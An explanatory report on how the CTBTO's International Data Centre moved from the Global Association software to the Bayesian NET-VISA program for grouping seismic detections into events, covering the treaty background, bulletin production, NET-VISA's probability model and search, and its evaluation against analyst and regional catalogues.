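# How new automated processing algorithms gained acceptance at the CTBTO's International Data Centre

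## What does the International Data Centre do, and where do its algorithms sit?

The International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna collects signals from a worldwide network of sensors and turns them into lists of events, mostly earthquakes, which governments can search for signs of a nuclear test. It is part of the secretariat of the CTBTO, the organisation that states set up to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Software makes the first version of each list, and analysts then correct it. From 2001 the IDC used a program called Global Association (GA) to decide which signals belong to the same event. In 2025 member states agreed that analysts could start from the output of a different program, NET-VISA, which grew out of a 2009 research workshop.

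### The treaty and its provisional organisation

The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, whether underground, under water or in the atmosphere. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1996, but it is still not in force. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on a fixed list have ratified it, and nine have not. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Nearly all other states support the treaty. Persico's *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (2026) reports that Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the totals to 188 signatories and 179 ratifications.

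The treaty's permanent organisation cannot exist until the treaty enters into force, so in November 1996 the signatories created a Preparatory Commission to build the verification system in advance. "CTBTO" usually refers to this Commission. A plenary of all signatories directs it (Mayhew and Höfter, *Navigating the CTBTO*), and a Provisional Technical Secretariat, which includes the IDC, does the daily work. Two working groups prepare recommendations for the plenary, Working Group A on budgets and administration and Working Group B (WGB) on verification. Technical experts from the member states attend WGB's sessions, which last about ten days, and a group of waveform experts within WGB looks at the kind of software discussed here. All these bodies aim to decide by consensus, which gives any unconvinced delegation considerable leverage.

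The IDC's mandate, in the CTBTO's words, is to "provisionally operate and test" the monitoring network. Its work is therefore called provisional operations. The IDC works every day and sends its results to states, but formally it is still preparing for the treaty to enter into force. Mayhew and Höfter report that some signatories see no need to maintain the network fully before then, while others answer that neglect now would cost more later and that the data are already valuable. The mandate to test leaves room to try new software, but states already use the results and care when they change.

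The network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), will have 321 stations when complete. The planned numbers in the table come from Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, a manual chapter written largely by IDC staff. The numbers of certified stations are CTBTO's count at the end of 2025.

| Station type | Planned | Certified | How data reach the IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | Continuously |
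| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | On request |
| Hydroacoustic (sound in the ocean) | 11 | 11 | Continuously |
| Infrasound (very low sound in the air) | 60 | 54 | Continuously |
| Radionuclide (radioactive particles and gases) | 80 | 73 | Daily |

Separate software processes radionuclide data. GA and NET-VISA work only on the other types, which the IDC calls waveform technologies because they all record waves.

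### From a signal to a bulletin

The first wave from a small earthquake or underground explosion might reach a primary seismic station a few minutes after the event. The station in this case is an array, a cluster of seismometers spread over several kilometres. Coyne and colleagues describe how software at the IDC processes the array's data in ten-minute blocks. It masks spikes and gaps, filters the record, and adds the traces from the separate seismometers together with small time shifts, so that a wave from a chosen direction adds up while the noise partly cancels. Each sum is called a beam. For every beam, the software divides the average signal over about one second by the average over about a minute, and counts a ratio above a preset threshold as a potential detection. In the chapter's example, from an array called GERES, three beams have ratios of 4.4, 7.5 and 3.0. Two of these pass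 their thresholds, and the software keeps the beam with the ratio of 7.5.

It then refines the arrival time, by two seconds at most, and measures the wave's amplitude and period. It also estimates the azimuth (the compass direction the wave came from) and the slowness (the inverse of the speed at which the wave crossed the array). Slowness gives a rough idea of distance, because waves from far away come up more steeply and so cross the array faster. All these steps are part of station processing, which reduces the event at this station to a row of numbers that can look much like a row produced by noise.

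Network processing searches the detections from all stations for sets that a single source could have produced. Travel-time tables give the time a wave needs to get from any point on the globe to any station, so a proposed time and place for an event implies an arrival time at each station. The software can then check whether the expected detections are there. The number of possible combinations makes this difficult. Many detections belong to no event, waves from several events may be crossing the network at once, and one detection may fit more than one event. GA and NET-VISA both do this job, by different methods.

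A proposed event also needs a minimum weight to enter a list. The first P wave (the fastest seismic wave) at a primary array adds 1.8, made up of 1.0 for its arrival time, 0.4 for azimuth and 0.4 for slowness. At a three-component station, which records motion in three directions at a single spot, the same wave adds 1.4. The automatic lists require 3.55, so two arrays are enough with 3.6, but an array and a three-component station total 3.2 and fall short unless a later wave adds weight. The reviewed bulletin that goes to states requires 4.6, which Coyne and colleagues equate with at least three primary stations, compared with two for the automatic lists. Hydroacoustic and infrasound stations count as primary here. Auxiliary stations add no weight, but their data help locate the event more precisely.

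The IDC runs network processing three times, adding newly arrived data each time, according to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*. The first run produces Standard Event List 1 (SEL1) within about an hour, from primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations only. Infrasound arrives too late for this run because it travels at roughly 0.3 kilometres a second and needs nearly an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres. For each event, SEL1 also triggers automatic requests for the relevant stretch of recording from auxiliary stations within 30 degrees (about 3,300 kilometres) of the estimated location, and from others likely to have recorded the event. SEL2 follows at about four hours with these recordings and the infrasound data, and SEL3 at about six hours with data that arrived late. Published delays vary somewhat. Coyne and colleagues put SEL2 at three hours, and another CTBTO article gives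 2, 6 and 12 hours for the three lists.

Analysts start with SEL3, going through its events and checking the waveforms behind them. The software often marks the onset of a wave (its "pick") a little early or late, and the analyst moves the mark. The analyst also adds arrivals that the software missed and deletes false events, which it created because unrelated detections happened to line up. Sometimes the software has split one large event into several or merged the signals of two real ones, and the analyst corrects this too. After the analysts finish with SEL3, a tool called Scanner proposes events that SEL3 lacks, using the fact that certain stations are very sensitive to small events in certain areas. Graham and Le Bras, in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*, give the order of work as first pass, Scanner, review and quality checking.

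Every event that analysts have reviewed and saved goes into the Late Event Bulletin (LEB). Those that meet the stricter weight requirement of 4.6 make up the Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB), the standard reviewed product for states. On an IDC conference poster, Qorbani counts 945,000 LEB events and 760,000 REB events over 25 years. Analysts therefore saved roughly 100 events a day, and about one in five did not qualify for the REB.

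Hardly any of these events are nuclear tests. The CTBTO's head, quoted in the Korea Times, counted fewer than twelve in the past three decades. After the REB is published, further software screens out events that look natural or come from non-nuclear human activity. According to Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, this step screens out 32 percent of events and leaves 14 percent in, while the rest are too small to consider or lack sufficient data. Even for the events left in, the IDC supplies data and bulletins but leaves the states to judge what happened.

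### Why network processing matters most to the analysts

An analyst can often fix an error in station processing with a small correction, such as moving a pick. Errors in network processing take more work. Before deleting a false event, the analyst has to examine the signals at the stations that supposedly recorded it. A missed event is harder still to fix, because someone has to notice that it is missing and then build it from unassociated detections. Around 2020, analysts made no systematic manual search for missed events once they had dealt with SEL3 and the proposals from Scanner. They added others only when they came across a strong signal that belonged to no event on the list. An event that network processing fails to form can therefore stay out of the REB permanently, even if several stations detected it.

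The auxiliary stations make this dependence stronger. The IDC requests their data based on events that network processing has already formed, so an event that the early runs miss does not prompt a request for extra recordings that might have helped a later run find it.

Time is the other reason. According to Coyne and colleagues, the target for publishing the REB is ten days under provisional operations and 48 hours once the treaty is in force. CTBTO puts actual practice at four to six days. To meet the later target, the IDC would have to publish in a third to half the time it takes now, and reducing errors in SEL3 is an obvious way to save time. Kvaerna's (2011) work for the Norwegian research institute NORSAR was another attempt at improvement, besides NET-VISA. It aimed to improve GA itself by using signal amplitudes and each station's probability of detecting an event, partly to test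 whether the events on the automatic lists were valid.

A program that only groups detections cannot use a signal that station processing failed to detect.

### Overlap and inconsistency

The IDC compares automatic lists by checking each against a bulletin that analysts have reviewed. Most of the argument about NET-VISA relies on two percentages.

Suppose one day's reference bulletin holds 100 events, the automatic list holds 120, and 80 events appear in both. Overlap is the share of reference events that the automatic list also contains, here 80/100, or 80 percent. The software missed the other 20. Inconsistency is the share of automatic events that the reference bulletin does not contain, here 40/120, or 33 percent.

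A good program has high overlap and low inconsistency, but the two can rise together. If the software produces 60 more events and 10 of them match the reference, overlap rises to 90 percent and inconsistency to 50 percent (90 of 180). Whether the longer list is better depends on how many wasted inspections one real event is worth, which neither percentage measures.

Neither measure shows whether an event was real, so a real event that the software finds and the analysts miss counts as an inconsistency. The results also depend on which bulletin is used as the reference. An automatic list may include an event seen at two stations; the analyst may confirm it, find no third station and save it in the LEB only. That event counts as a match when the list is compared with the LEB but as an inconsistency when it is compared with the REB. The rules therefore guarantee some inconsistency with the REB,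 and a high rate need not mean that the software produces false events at that rate. The number of matches also depends on how far apart two events may be in time and place and still count as the same one.

### Four degrees of acceptance

"The IDC accepted the algorithm" can mean at least four things, and the consequences of a mistake grow from each to the next.

In an off-line test, the new program runs on archived data away from the live system, so States receive nothing different and a bad result wastes only the effort of the test. As a supplement, the program runs on live data, and analysts still receive everything the old program finds. They see the new program's additional events only after they have worked through SEL3. They add the useful ones to the bulletin and lose some time on the bad ones.

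That protection ends when analysts start from the new program's list instead of the old SEL3. An event that the old program would have formed and the new one does not may then be missing from the REB. The most far-reaching step is to issue the new list as the standard automatic product, under the names SEL1, SEL2 and SEL3. States then receive the program's output within hours, before any analyst has corrected it. This change affects every National Data Centre (a state's own centre for receiving and analysing IMS data) that uses those lists.

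All IDC analysts have had NET-VISA as a supplement since January 2018. CTBTO reports that in 2025 WGB accepted the NET-VISA bulletin as the starting point for interactive analysis in provisional operations. WGB also agreed that authorised users in member states could receive the bulletin, which is a step towards the last degree. However, in its account of the decision, CTBTO does not describe the bulletin as the official SEL3 or mention SEL1 or SEL2.

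## How does NET-VISA differ from the software it was meant to replace?

Both programs use the detections from station processing to produce a list of events. GA starts its search from places on the Earth and relies largely on rules to decide which candidate events to keep. NET-VISA starts from the detections and judges each candidate by calculating how much more probable those detections are if the event happened than if it did not.

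### How Global Association builds an event

GA divides the Earth's surface into grid cells and examines every cell as a possible source. For each cell, it compares predicted arrival times, azimuths and slownesses with the detections and forms candidate events from all the combinations that fit.

This produces far too many candidates. An earthquake near the border between two cells can produce a candidate in both, with slightly different sets of detections, and one detection may belong to several candidates that cannot all be right. GA resolves these conflicts with an optimisation based on seismological rules. People have to tune the rules' many parameters by hand, which is slow and difficult.

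Some of GA's rules concern particular types of wave, which seismologists call phases. *NET-VISA*, the 2013 article by Arora, Russell and Sudderth that describes the newer program, gives the example of two waves that travel along the top of the Earth's mantle, the faster Pn and the slower Sn. GA adds an Sn detection to an event only if it has also added a Pn detection. It cannot change a phase label set by an earlier step, even if the label later looks wrong. GA can add detections from auxiliary stations to an existing event, but it cannot use them to start one.

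Once GA has a cluster of detections, it calculates the event's time and location. It starts with a location from the grid search and predicts when each wave should have arrived and from what direction. It then adjusts the event's time and location to reduce the sum of the squared differences between prediction and measurement, and repeats these steps until the adjustments become very small. The calculation uses only the detections in the cluster, so a station that should have recorded the event but did not has no influence on the location.

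The name "Global Association" can be confusing because the CTBTO also uses it for the task itself. In the conference abstract *Assessment of the Detection Performance of Global Association Algorithms* (2013), the phrase means any conversion of signal measurements into the times and places of events.

### Where GA came from

Computer scientists had applied artificial intelligence to this problem before GA existed. The American contractor SAIC and its partners built the Intelligent Monitoring System (which shares its initials with the treaty's network) and ran it almost continuously from 1989. The first version handled two seismic arrays in Norway, and a later one could take data from any network. Its Expert System for Association and Location (ESAL) grouped the detections using rules written by specialists. Publications from 1993 describe this knowledge-based system and a companion technique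 in which neural networks provisionally classified each wave by type.

Rule-based reasoning became a burden as the number of stations grew. Ballard, Draelos and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States wrote in *PEDAL* (2011) that the expert-system approach coped poorly with large numbers of detections. GA, which SAIC described in a 1994 report, was an improvement because it could easily share the work among many processors. The idea of testing preset places was older than GA. *On the use of regionalized wave propagation characteristics in automatic global phase association*, a 1992 Norwegian report, describes a 1989 method that matched detections to the arrivals predicted for a fixed set of target locations, though it is not clear whether GA took the idea from there.

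GA has run at the IDC since 2001, by most accounts with only minor changes. But Walsh, of the CTBTO, described in 2025 how staff had adapted or rewritten parts of it to handle infrasound signals better. The documentation was updated less than the code. Young (2020), in *Using the NDC Forum to Track & Resolve Issues*, noted that most of the IDC's manual on waveform processing, which includes a chapter on network processing, dated from 1999 and that its latest revision was from 2002. The manual left out some processing details and covered few, if any, of the algorithms added since.

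Ballard and colleagues complained that GA had proved hard to tune and that the quality of SEL3 had changed little in a decade. Their proposed replacement, PEDAL, still used a grid but made it finer, with 383,753 points, including some below the surface in regions of deep earthquakes. NET-VISA differed more from GA, because it also replaced GA's rules with an explicit calculation of probabilities.

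### NET-VISA's model of events, waves and stations

NET-VISA contains a generative model, that is, a set of probability distributions from which one could produce artificial data. One would draw some events at random, send their waves through the Earth, and let each station record a wave, miss it or report noise. The program uses the model in reverse. It takes the detections that the stations reported and searches for the set of events that best explains them. By Bayes' rule,

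P(events | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections | events)

where the bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the prior for events. A set of events does well if it is plausible in itself and would probably have led to these detections. Arora, in *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, the thesis behind the program, calls this an open-universe model. The program does not know in advance how many events there were and has to infer the number along with their times and places.

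The 2013 version uses a simple prior for events, which assumes that they occur at random at a constant average rate of about 4.6 an hour. All depths down to 700 kilometres are equally likely. Magnitudes start at 2, and events become ten times rarer with each further unit. For location, 99.9 percent of the probability follows the pattern of past events and the remaining 0.1 percent is spread evenly over the globe, so that an explosion in a place without earthquakes still has some probability. Whether that probability is high enough was later disputed.

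For each event, the model then gives the probability that a given station detects each of 14 phases. This probability depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance from the station. The model estimates these probabilities separately for each station from past data. Where a station has little data, its estimates move towards the average of all stations.

If a station does detect the wave, the measurements will differ somewhat from the predictions. The model describes the errors in arrival time, azimuth and slowness with Laplace distributions. For an error r, the probability density is

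(1/2b) × exp(−|r − μ| / b)

where μ is the usual bias at that station for that phase and b is the spread. The curve has a sharp peak and thicker tails than the familiar Gaussian bell curve, which GA's squared differences imply. Suppose b is one second and μ is zero. An arrival that is ten seconds off then has a density about 22,000 times lower than a perfect one. Under a Gaussian with the same variance, the factor would be about 70 billion. One badly timed detection can therefore drag a least-squares location a long way, while NET-VISA can more easily accept it as an unusually large error. Arora and colleagues chose the Laplace form because it fitted the observed errors better.

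The model also has a distribution for the amplitude of each phase, given the event's magnitude, depth and distance. Another table gives the chance that station processing has mislabelled one phase as another, so NET-VISA can change labels that GA has to use as given.

Every detection belongs to one of three classes. An associated detection is a phase from one of the events in the list. A false detection comes from noise, or from something too small to count as an event. A coda detection comes from the tail of an earlier signal at the same station. The ground keeps shaking after a wave's first peak, and a later peak can trigger the detector again. Up to half of all detections in the network's data are coda detections. They resemble the earlier detection in direction and slowness, so coda detections from several stations can together look like signals from a second event. Without a separate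 class for them, the program would report false events.

The full model multiplies four factors:

P(events) × P(associated detections | events) × P(false detections) × P(coda detections | the detections before them)

The second factor includes every station and phase for which the events produced no detection. The formula also assumes that errors at different stations are independent, which is reasonable because the stations are far apart. The assumption is weaker for two phases at the same station, where Arora and colleagues found some correlation in the timing errors but judged it too small to matter much.

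### Which parts NET-VISA learns, and from what

The IDC uses the term "priors" for all the probability distributions that NET-VISA takes from past data, including those for measurement errors. The 2013 version learned them from two and a half months of data, with 8,313 events in the LEB and more than 1.1 million detections. By about 2020, the IDC's version drew on several sources.

| Part of the model | Source of its values | Updated |
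|---|---|---|
| Where events occur, including depth | Ten years of the International Seismological Centre's catalogue | No |
| Errors in time, azimuth, slowness and amplitude at seismic stations | The latest 60 days of the LEB | Weekly |
| Hydroacoustic signals | Archived data for each station, over a longer period because such events are rare | Seldom |
| Infrasound signals | One year of data | No |

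The International Seismological Centre, in Britain, collects bulletins from agencies around the world, so its catalogue contains many earthquakes that the treaty's own stations are too sparse to record. The LEB is the natural source for estimating measurement errors, because analysts have checked which detections belong to which event. Experts later questioned whether the weekly updates were necessary.

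The LEB does not mark coda detections, however, so Arora and colleagues had to label them with a rule of thumb. They counted a detection that belonged to no event as coda if it came within 30 seconds of another at the same station, with a similar azimuth and slowness. People therefore still set some values in NET-VISA by hand, including the 0.1 percent for unexpected locations. But NET-VISA has far fewer hand-set values than GA, and it can estimate most of the values for a new station from that station's data.

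The model needed extra terms for the acoustic technologies. For hydroacoustic signals, it includes the chance that an island or continent blocks the path. For infrasound, it describes local sources that produce signals for long periods, so that the program does not build events from those signals.

### The event score, and why silence counts

NET-VISA decides whether to keep an event by calculating a score, the ratio of two probabilities. The numerator assumes that the event exists and caused the detections that the program has assigned to it. The denominator assumes that there was no such event and that those detections were false or coda. Written out, the score is the prior for the event multiplied by one factor for every combination of station and phase:

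- for a detection, the probability of detecting the wave, times the ratio of how well the measurements fit the event to how well they fit a false or coda detection;
- for no detection, the probability of missing the wave.

A score above 1 means that the data are more probable with the event than without it, so the program keeps the event.

Suppose stations A and B each report a detection that could come from a magnitude 4 event, and station C reports none. The figures here are invented, and the example uses only one phase per station. The prior is 0.001. Station A detects 80 percent of such events, and its measurements fit the event 100 times better than they fit noise, so its factor is 0.8 × 100 = 80. Station B detects 70 percent, with a fit 80 times better, so its factor is 56. If C is a quiet station nearby that detects 90 percent of such events, the missing detection has a factor of only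 0.1. The score is then 0.001 × 80 × 56 × 0.1 = 0.45, and NET-VISA discards the event. If C is a distant or noisy station that detects only 20 percent, the factor is 0.8, the score is 3.6, and NET-VISA keeps the event.

A missing detection can also change the event's estimated size. A smaller event might have a detection probability of 0.6 at A and 0.5 at both B and C. If the quality of fit and the prior stay the same, the score with the nearby C becomes 0.001 × 60 × 40 × 0.5 = 1.2. The program would keep the event after all, with a lower magnitude.

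Under the weight rule for the automatic lists, A and B are enough if both are primary arrays, whatever C recorded. GA includes some information on how likely a phase is to be observed at a given distance and magnitude, but NET-VISA has a more detailed detection model and uses it both to judge the event and to locate it.

NET-VISA's inferences depend on accurate detection probabilities. A very large earthquake can raise the background noise for days, and Arora and colleagues note that most stations may then hardly detect even a magnitude 6 aftershock. Their model keeps the probabilities at normal levels, so it would treat the missing detections as evidence against a real event. It also ignores the direction waves come from, although the rock around a station may make the station much more sensitive to waves from one side than from another.

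An event on 22 March 2009 shows how the parts combine. Analysts placed it in the ocean north of New Zealand and gave it a magnitude of 3.5. Both programs used detections from two Australian arrays but differed on the third station. NET-VISA used an Sn detection from New Zealand, where station processing had found no Pn. GA's rule would have excluded that detection, and GA used a P detection from Argentina instead. As a result, GA placed the event well to the west of the analysts' location and 52 seconds later. Arora and colleagues scored all three versions with NET-VISA's model, which gave 16.0 for NET-VISA's version, 13.3 for the analysts' and −1.8 for GA's. A ratio of probabilities cannot be negative, so these scores must be logarithms, with the threshold at 0 instead of 1. Later CTBTO work also uses a logarithm for the location part of the score.

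NET-VISA's version scores 17.8 higher than GA's. Based on the published figures, roughly 6.9 of that comes from the three detections and 7.3 from the location prior. If the figures are natural logarithms, about 1.2 comes from magnitude, because GA's event was larger and therefore rarer. The remaining 2.4 or so comes from the detection probabilities across the network, since GA's larger event should have produced more detections. The history of earthquakes at the two places therefore mattered slightly more than the three detections, at least for an event with so few.

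This comparison is not neutral, because NET-VISA's own model did the scoring. The model also gave NET-VISA's location a higher score than that of the analysts, who had found the missing Pn by hand. Arora and colleagues took the case as a warning about reporting a single best location, because the probability had several separate peaks and the program had picked one about two degrees from the peak near the analysts' location.

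### How the search works

No computer could score every possible set of events, so NET-VISA improves a provisional answer step by step. In the 2013 experiments, it worked on 30 minutes of possible event times at once, together with all the detections those events could have caused. It started by classifying every new detection as false or coda.

The birth move proposes events by treating each detection in turn as a P wave from an event at the surface. The azimuth gives a direction and the slowness gives a rough distance, so a single detection is enough for a first guess at the time and place. The program tries locations within five degrees of this point, at magnitudes 3 and 4, and looks for other detections that fit. If the best event scores above 1, the program saves it, removes the detections it used, and starts again with the rest.

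Two further moves then alternate many times. The improve-arrival move takes one detection and compares all the phases of all the events that could have caused it. It then either assigns the detection to the best match, unless another detection at that station fits the same phase better, or returns it to the false or coda class. The improve-event move tries 100 random changes to an event's location, depth, time and magnitude and keeps the version with the highest score. Together, they can undo early mistakes, for instance by reassigning a detection to an event that explains it better.

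The death move then deletes every event with a score below 1. After one more round of improvements, the program moves forward 15 minutes and repeats the process. An event becomes final once it is too old for any more of its waves to arrive.

This search is much more selective than GA's pass over the whole globe, but it depends on at least one detection pointing to roughly the right place. Arora and colleagues found that the great majority of events had a detection that pointed to within five degrees of the event, but an event without one might never become a candidate. The search can also settle on an answer that no small change would improve, even though a very different set of events would score higher. In their experiments, it was still faster and more accurate than simple versions of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard random-sampling method that sometimes accepts a worse answer so that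 it can go on to find a better one.

### What the two programs share

Despite these differences, NET-VISA can take GA's place in the IDC's system. Both programs read the same detections, treat an event as a single point in space and time, and predict arrivals from IASPEI-91, a standard set of travel-time tables in which wave speed depends only on depth. They can use the same regional and station corrections, and they write their results to the same kinds of database table.

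NET-VISA reports only the most probable bulletin it finds, whereas a fully Bayesian program would report a range of possible bulletins with their probabilities. Arora and colleagues accepted this compromise so that they could compare NET-VISA's output directly with SEL3. The IDC could run either program on a day's data without changing station processing, and anyone could then match the two bulletins event by event against the LEB.

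Such a comparison still does not isolate the effect of the Bayesian method, because NET-VISA also lets detections from auxiliary stations start an event. Arora and colleagues concede that this gives it a slight advantage, and the IDC might have gained part of that advantage by relaxing GA's rule against such events. The project's planned second stage, SIG-VISA, would be harder to compare or install because it would work directly from waveforms and also take over signal detection.

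## How did an outside research group come to work on treaty data?

GA came from SAIC, a contractor that had worked on nuclear monitoring for years, while NET-VISA came from computer scientists who first had to learn seismology. The CTBTO brought in the computer scientists while it was preparing a scientific conference.

### The conferences and the 2009 workshop

CTBTO began its outreach to scientists with a symposium in June 2006. A second meeting, the International Scientific Studies Conference, drew 600 participants from 99 countries to Vienna from 10 to 12 June 2009. CTBTO (2011) reports that the conference aimed to have independent scientists assess how ready the verification system was and look for new techniques that could improve it or make it cheaper. The conference passed no formal recommendations, so it did not commit the IDC to any action.

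The conference had a separate session on data mining. According to the CTBTO, a view had formed in 2008 that machine learning might offer radically new ways to process IMS data, and some projects were under way before the conference opened. Tibor Tóth, then head of the CTBTO, also argued that better automatic processing could reduce the analysts' workload and so the cost to member states.

The preparations included a workshop from 23 to 27 March 2009, listed as a "Boot Camp" for seismology in *The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood* (Le Bras, Arora and colleagues, 2019). CTBTO experts explained their data and problems, and machine-learning researchers explained what their methods could do. The workshop led to a proof-of-concept project with the group of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

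Russell's group already had a method that suited the problem. In 2005 he and his colleagues had published a model for detecting aircraft when it is unknown how many there are and which radar blips are real. Arora, Russell and colleagues modelled seismic events similarly in *Global seismic monitoring as probabilistic inference* (2010). They thanked several seismologists for explaining the field, including Ronan Le Bras of the IDC. Le Bras was also the first author of the 1994 report on GA, so he helped to develop both the old program and its replacement.

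Accounts differ on when the project began. The news site CBRNE Central says 2007, when the CTBTO was looking for better software. *Machine Learning at the CTBTO* (Le Bras, Russell and colleagues, 2011) dates the CTBTO's wider conference project, which included machine learning, to 2008. Work on NET-VISA itself began in 2009, the year given in *Global Seismic Monitoring* (Arora, Russell and colleagues, 2011) and in their longer 2013 article. That year also fits the March workshop and the data they used, which start on 22 March 2009. By 2011 the IDC was evaluating a prototype.

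NET-VISA was one of several projects. Mackey, Kleiner and Jordan, also at Berkeley, presented *Improved Automated Seismic Event Extraction Using Machine Learning* (2009), which led to a program that predicts which SEL3 events analysts will reject. *Supervised Classification Methods for Seismic Phase Identification* (Schneider, Given and colleagues, 2010) came from a joint effort by Carnegie Mellon University and the IDC to label seismic waves. Le Bras and colleagues classed both as short-term projects. They considered NET-VISA a longer-term project because it would replace a key part of the system, but still expected the prototype to be ready for operational testing within a year.

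The Berkeley group continued to meet with the same community. Russell spoke to WGB in early 2010, and in June 2011 a technical meeting on machine learning and large earthquake sequences took place just before the CTBTO's first Science and Technology conference. The CTBTO has held these conferences every two years since, giving the researchers regular chances to present results to the experts who would later have to judge the software.

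### Why the data were not public, and how outsiders get them

Member states have a right to IMS data, but researchers need permission. The Preparatory Commission regulated access early on, in CTBTO's *Decision on access to IMS data and IDC products* (1998), and adopted terms for contractors at its fourteenth session. Under CTBTO's terms, a scientific organisation had to state which data it needed and why. It could publish only as much data as its scientific results required and could not pass the data on.

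Contractors also could not receive bulletins that included the IDC's event-screening criteria. The reason is probably political, because a screened bulletin comes close to a list of suspicious events, and states make the final judgement about those events.

The virtual Data Exploitation Centre (vDEC), which also came out of the March workshop, gave researchers a regular way to apply. CTBTO's *ISS09 Book of Abstracts* (2009) describes it as a "strategic initiative" in support of data processing. Outsiders would use the planned centre to develop, install and test new algorithms on IMS data, and the centre would help find funding for their projects.

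Applicants now submit a request, and CTBTO tells them to allow two to four weeks for IDC staff to review it. The contract is free but contains legal requirements (Kusmierczyk-Michulec, Phiri and Saragiotis, 2023). CTBTO's *For Researchers and Experts* lists seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide data, which are available for research connected with the development of the IMS or IDC, or for other purposes named in the contract. Researchers may publish their findings.

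Russell's group received three months of data, about 660 gigabytes. The pairing of automatic detections with analysts' corrections was valuable to the project because a program could learn from it how the automatic system goes wrong. Erik Sudderth of Brown University, a member of the group, considered that pairing a goldmine, according to CBRNE Central.

The group was independent of the IDC's usual suppliers, but the CTBTO partly funded all three researchers who wrote the 2013 article. By then Arora and Russell also had a company, Bayesian Logic, through which Arora was still working with IDC staff in 2019.

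### Results from one week of data

Arora and colleagues divided the three months into a week for validation, a week for testing and the rest for training. Developers use validation data to compare versions of a program and should leave test data untouched until the end. All the main results in the 2010 and 2013 papers come from the validation week, 22 to 29 March 2009, which was also the week of the workshop. Neither paper reports results from the test week.

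The validation week had roughly 120,000 detections and 832 events in the LEB, which served as the reference. An automatic event counted as a match if it lay within 5 degrees (about 550 kilometres) and 50 seconds of an LEB event, and each event could match only one other. The papers report recall, which is the same as overlap, and precision, which is 100 percent minus the inconsistency. The table gives recall in percent for GA's list and for two versions of NET-VISA.

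| Events in the LEB | SEL3 (GA) | NET-VISA, 2010 | NET-VISA, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (832) | 69.7 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Magnitude 2 to 3 (36) | 50.0 | 75.0 | 88.9 |
| Magnitude 3 to 4 (558) | 66.5 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| Magnitude above 4 (164) | 86.6 | 93.3 | 92.1 |
| Magnitude unknown (74) | 64.9 | 85.1 | 83.8 |

GA missed about 252 events and the 2013 version of NET-VISA missed about 96, a reduction of 62 percent. This is the source of the often-repeated figure of 60 percent. The same calculation gives 55 percent for the 2010 version, and the 2011 paper gives a figure of around 50. NET-VISA's users can raise the score an event needs to be listed, which makes the list shorter and more reliable. With the threshold set to match GA's precision, the 2013 version's recall was at least 18 percentage points higher, and with recall matched, its precision was at least 38 points higher. The improvement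 therefore did not come simply from listing more events. Locations were about as accurate as GA's, with an average error of 97 kilometres against 99.

Most of the gain came from events with little data. An event's location is poorly constrained if all the stations that detected it lie on one side. GA found 48.8 percent of the 244 events whose stations left a gap of more than 270 degrees around the compass, and NET-VISA found 77.0 percent. Both programs found all 55 events that had stations all around them. NET-VISA did slightly worse on very deep earthquakes, finding 17 of the 31 events below 400 kilometres, while GA found 20. Arora and colleagues suspected that the cause was the model's assumption that all depths are equally likely, but they considered the sample too small for a firm finding.

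### Checking the analysts' bulletin against regional catalogues

The LEB is an imperfect reference, and its errors can favour either program. Analysts start from SEL3, so an event that GA found is more likely to be in the LEB. Le Bras and colleagues concluded that the comparison was probably biased in GA's favour. They suggested giving the two automatic lists to two equally experienced analysts for a few days, to see how much the starting list affected the final bulletin.

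Regional networks offer a more independent check because they have many more stations in their own area than the IMS. The table shows the percentages Arora and colleagues reported in 2013 when they compared the LEB and NET-VISA with four regional catalogues for the same week.

| Region | Events in catalogue | LEB recall | NET-VISA recall | NET-VISA precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1,565 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 83.3 |
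| Continental United States | 132 | 3.0 | 14.4 | 90.5 |
| Italy | 96 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 66.7 |
| Kazakhstan | 65 | 16.9 | 29.2 | 70.4 |

NET-VISA found more catalogued events than the analysts in every region, so some of the events counted as false when compared with the LEB were real. One was a magnitude 3.2 event in central Asia. NET-VISA detected it from waves at three stations and placed it roughly 100 kilometres from the regional network's location. Only one of the three was a primary station, which helps explain why GA missed it.

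It is much less clear how many of NET-VISA's extra events were real. For the same week, Le Bras and colleagues reported in 2011 that only 7 of its 35 events in the United States matched the national catalogue, a precision of 20 percent. The 2013 figures correspond to 19 of 21. The later comparison used a newer version of the program and a catalogue with 132 events instead of 33, which makes matches easier. But the 2013 article does not explain the difference, and the earlier figures for Japan (33 of 52) and central Asia (50 of 166) were also lower. The matching rule is also loose. The Japanese catalogue has an event about every six minutes, so by a rough calculation one in ten events placed there at random would match a catalogue event.

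### How much one week could establish

The gap between 252 and 96 missed events is too large to be due to chance. The week of data was enough to show that GA was failing to form many events from detections it already had, and that a different way of grouping detections could recover them, which justified further work. The exact size of the gain is less certain, because the developers tested successive versions on this same week and may have tuned the program to it.

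The conditions were also favourable because the training data, from 5 April to 20 June 2009, came immediately after the week under evaluation, so the station network had hardly changed. A program in daily use can learn only from past data, and the set of stations changes over time. Le Bras and colleagues found that the program that predicts which SEL3 events analysts will reject performed 25 to 30 percent worse when its training and evaluation data came from different periods. They attributed the drop to changes in the network.

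The group could learn little from a week of ordinary earthquakes about how NET-VISA would handle rare situations, such as the days after a very large earthquake, and nothing about how it would handle nuclear tests. They therefore ran it separately on North Korea's test of 25 May 2009, using a model trained on the year to 1 April 2009, which contained no North Korean test. NET-VISA found the explosion and linked it to detections at 53 stations, compared with 39 for GA. This was reassuring, but it was a single large explosion that dozens of stations had recorded. Detecting a small one would depend much more on the model's assumptions.

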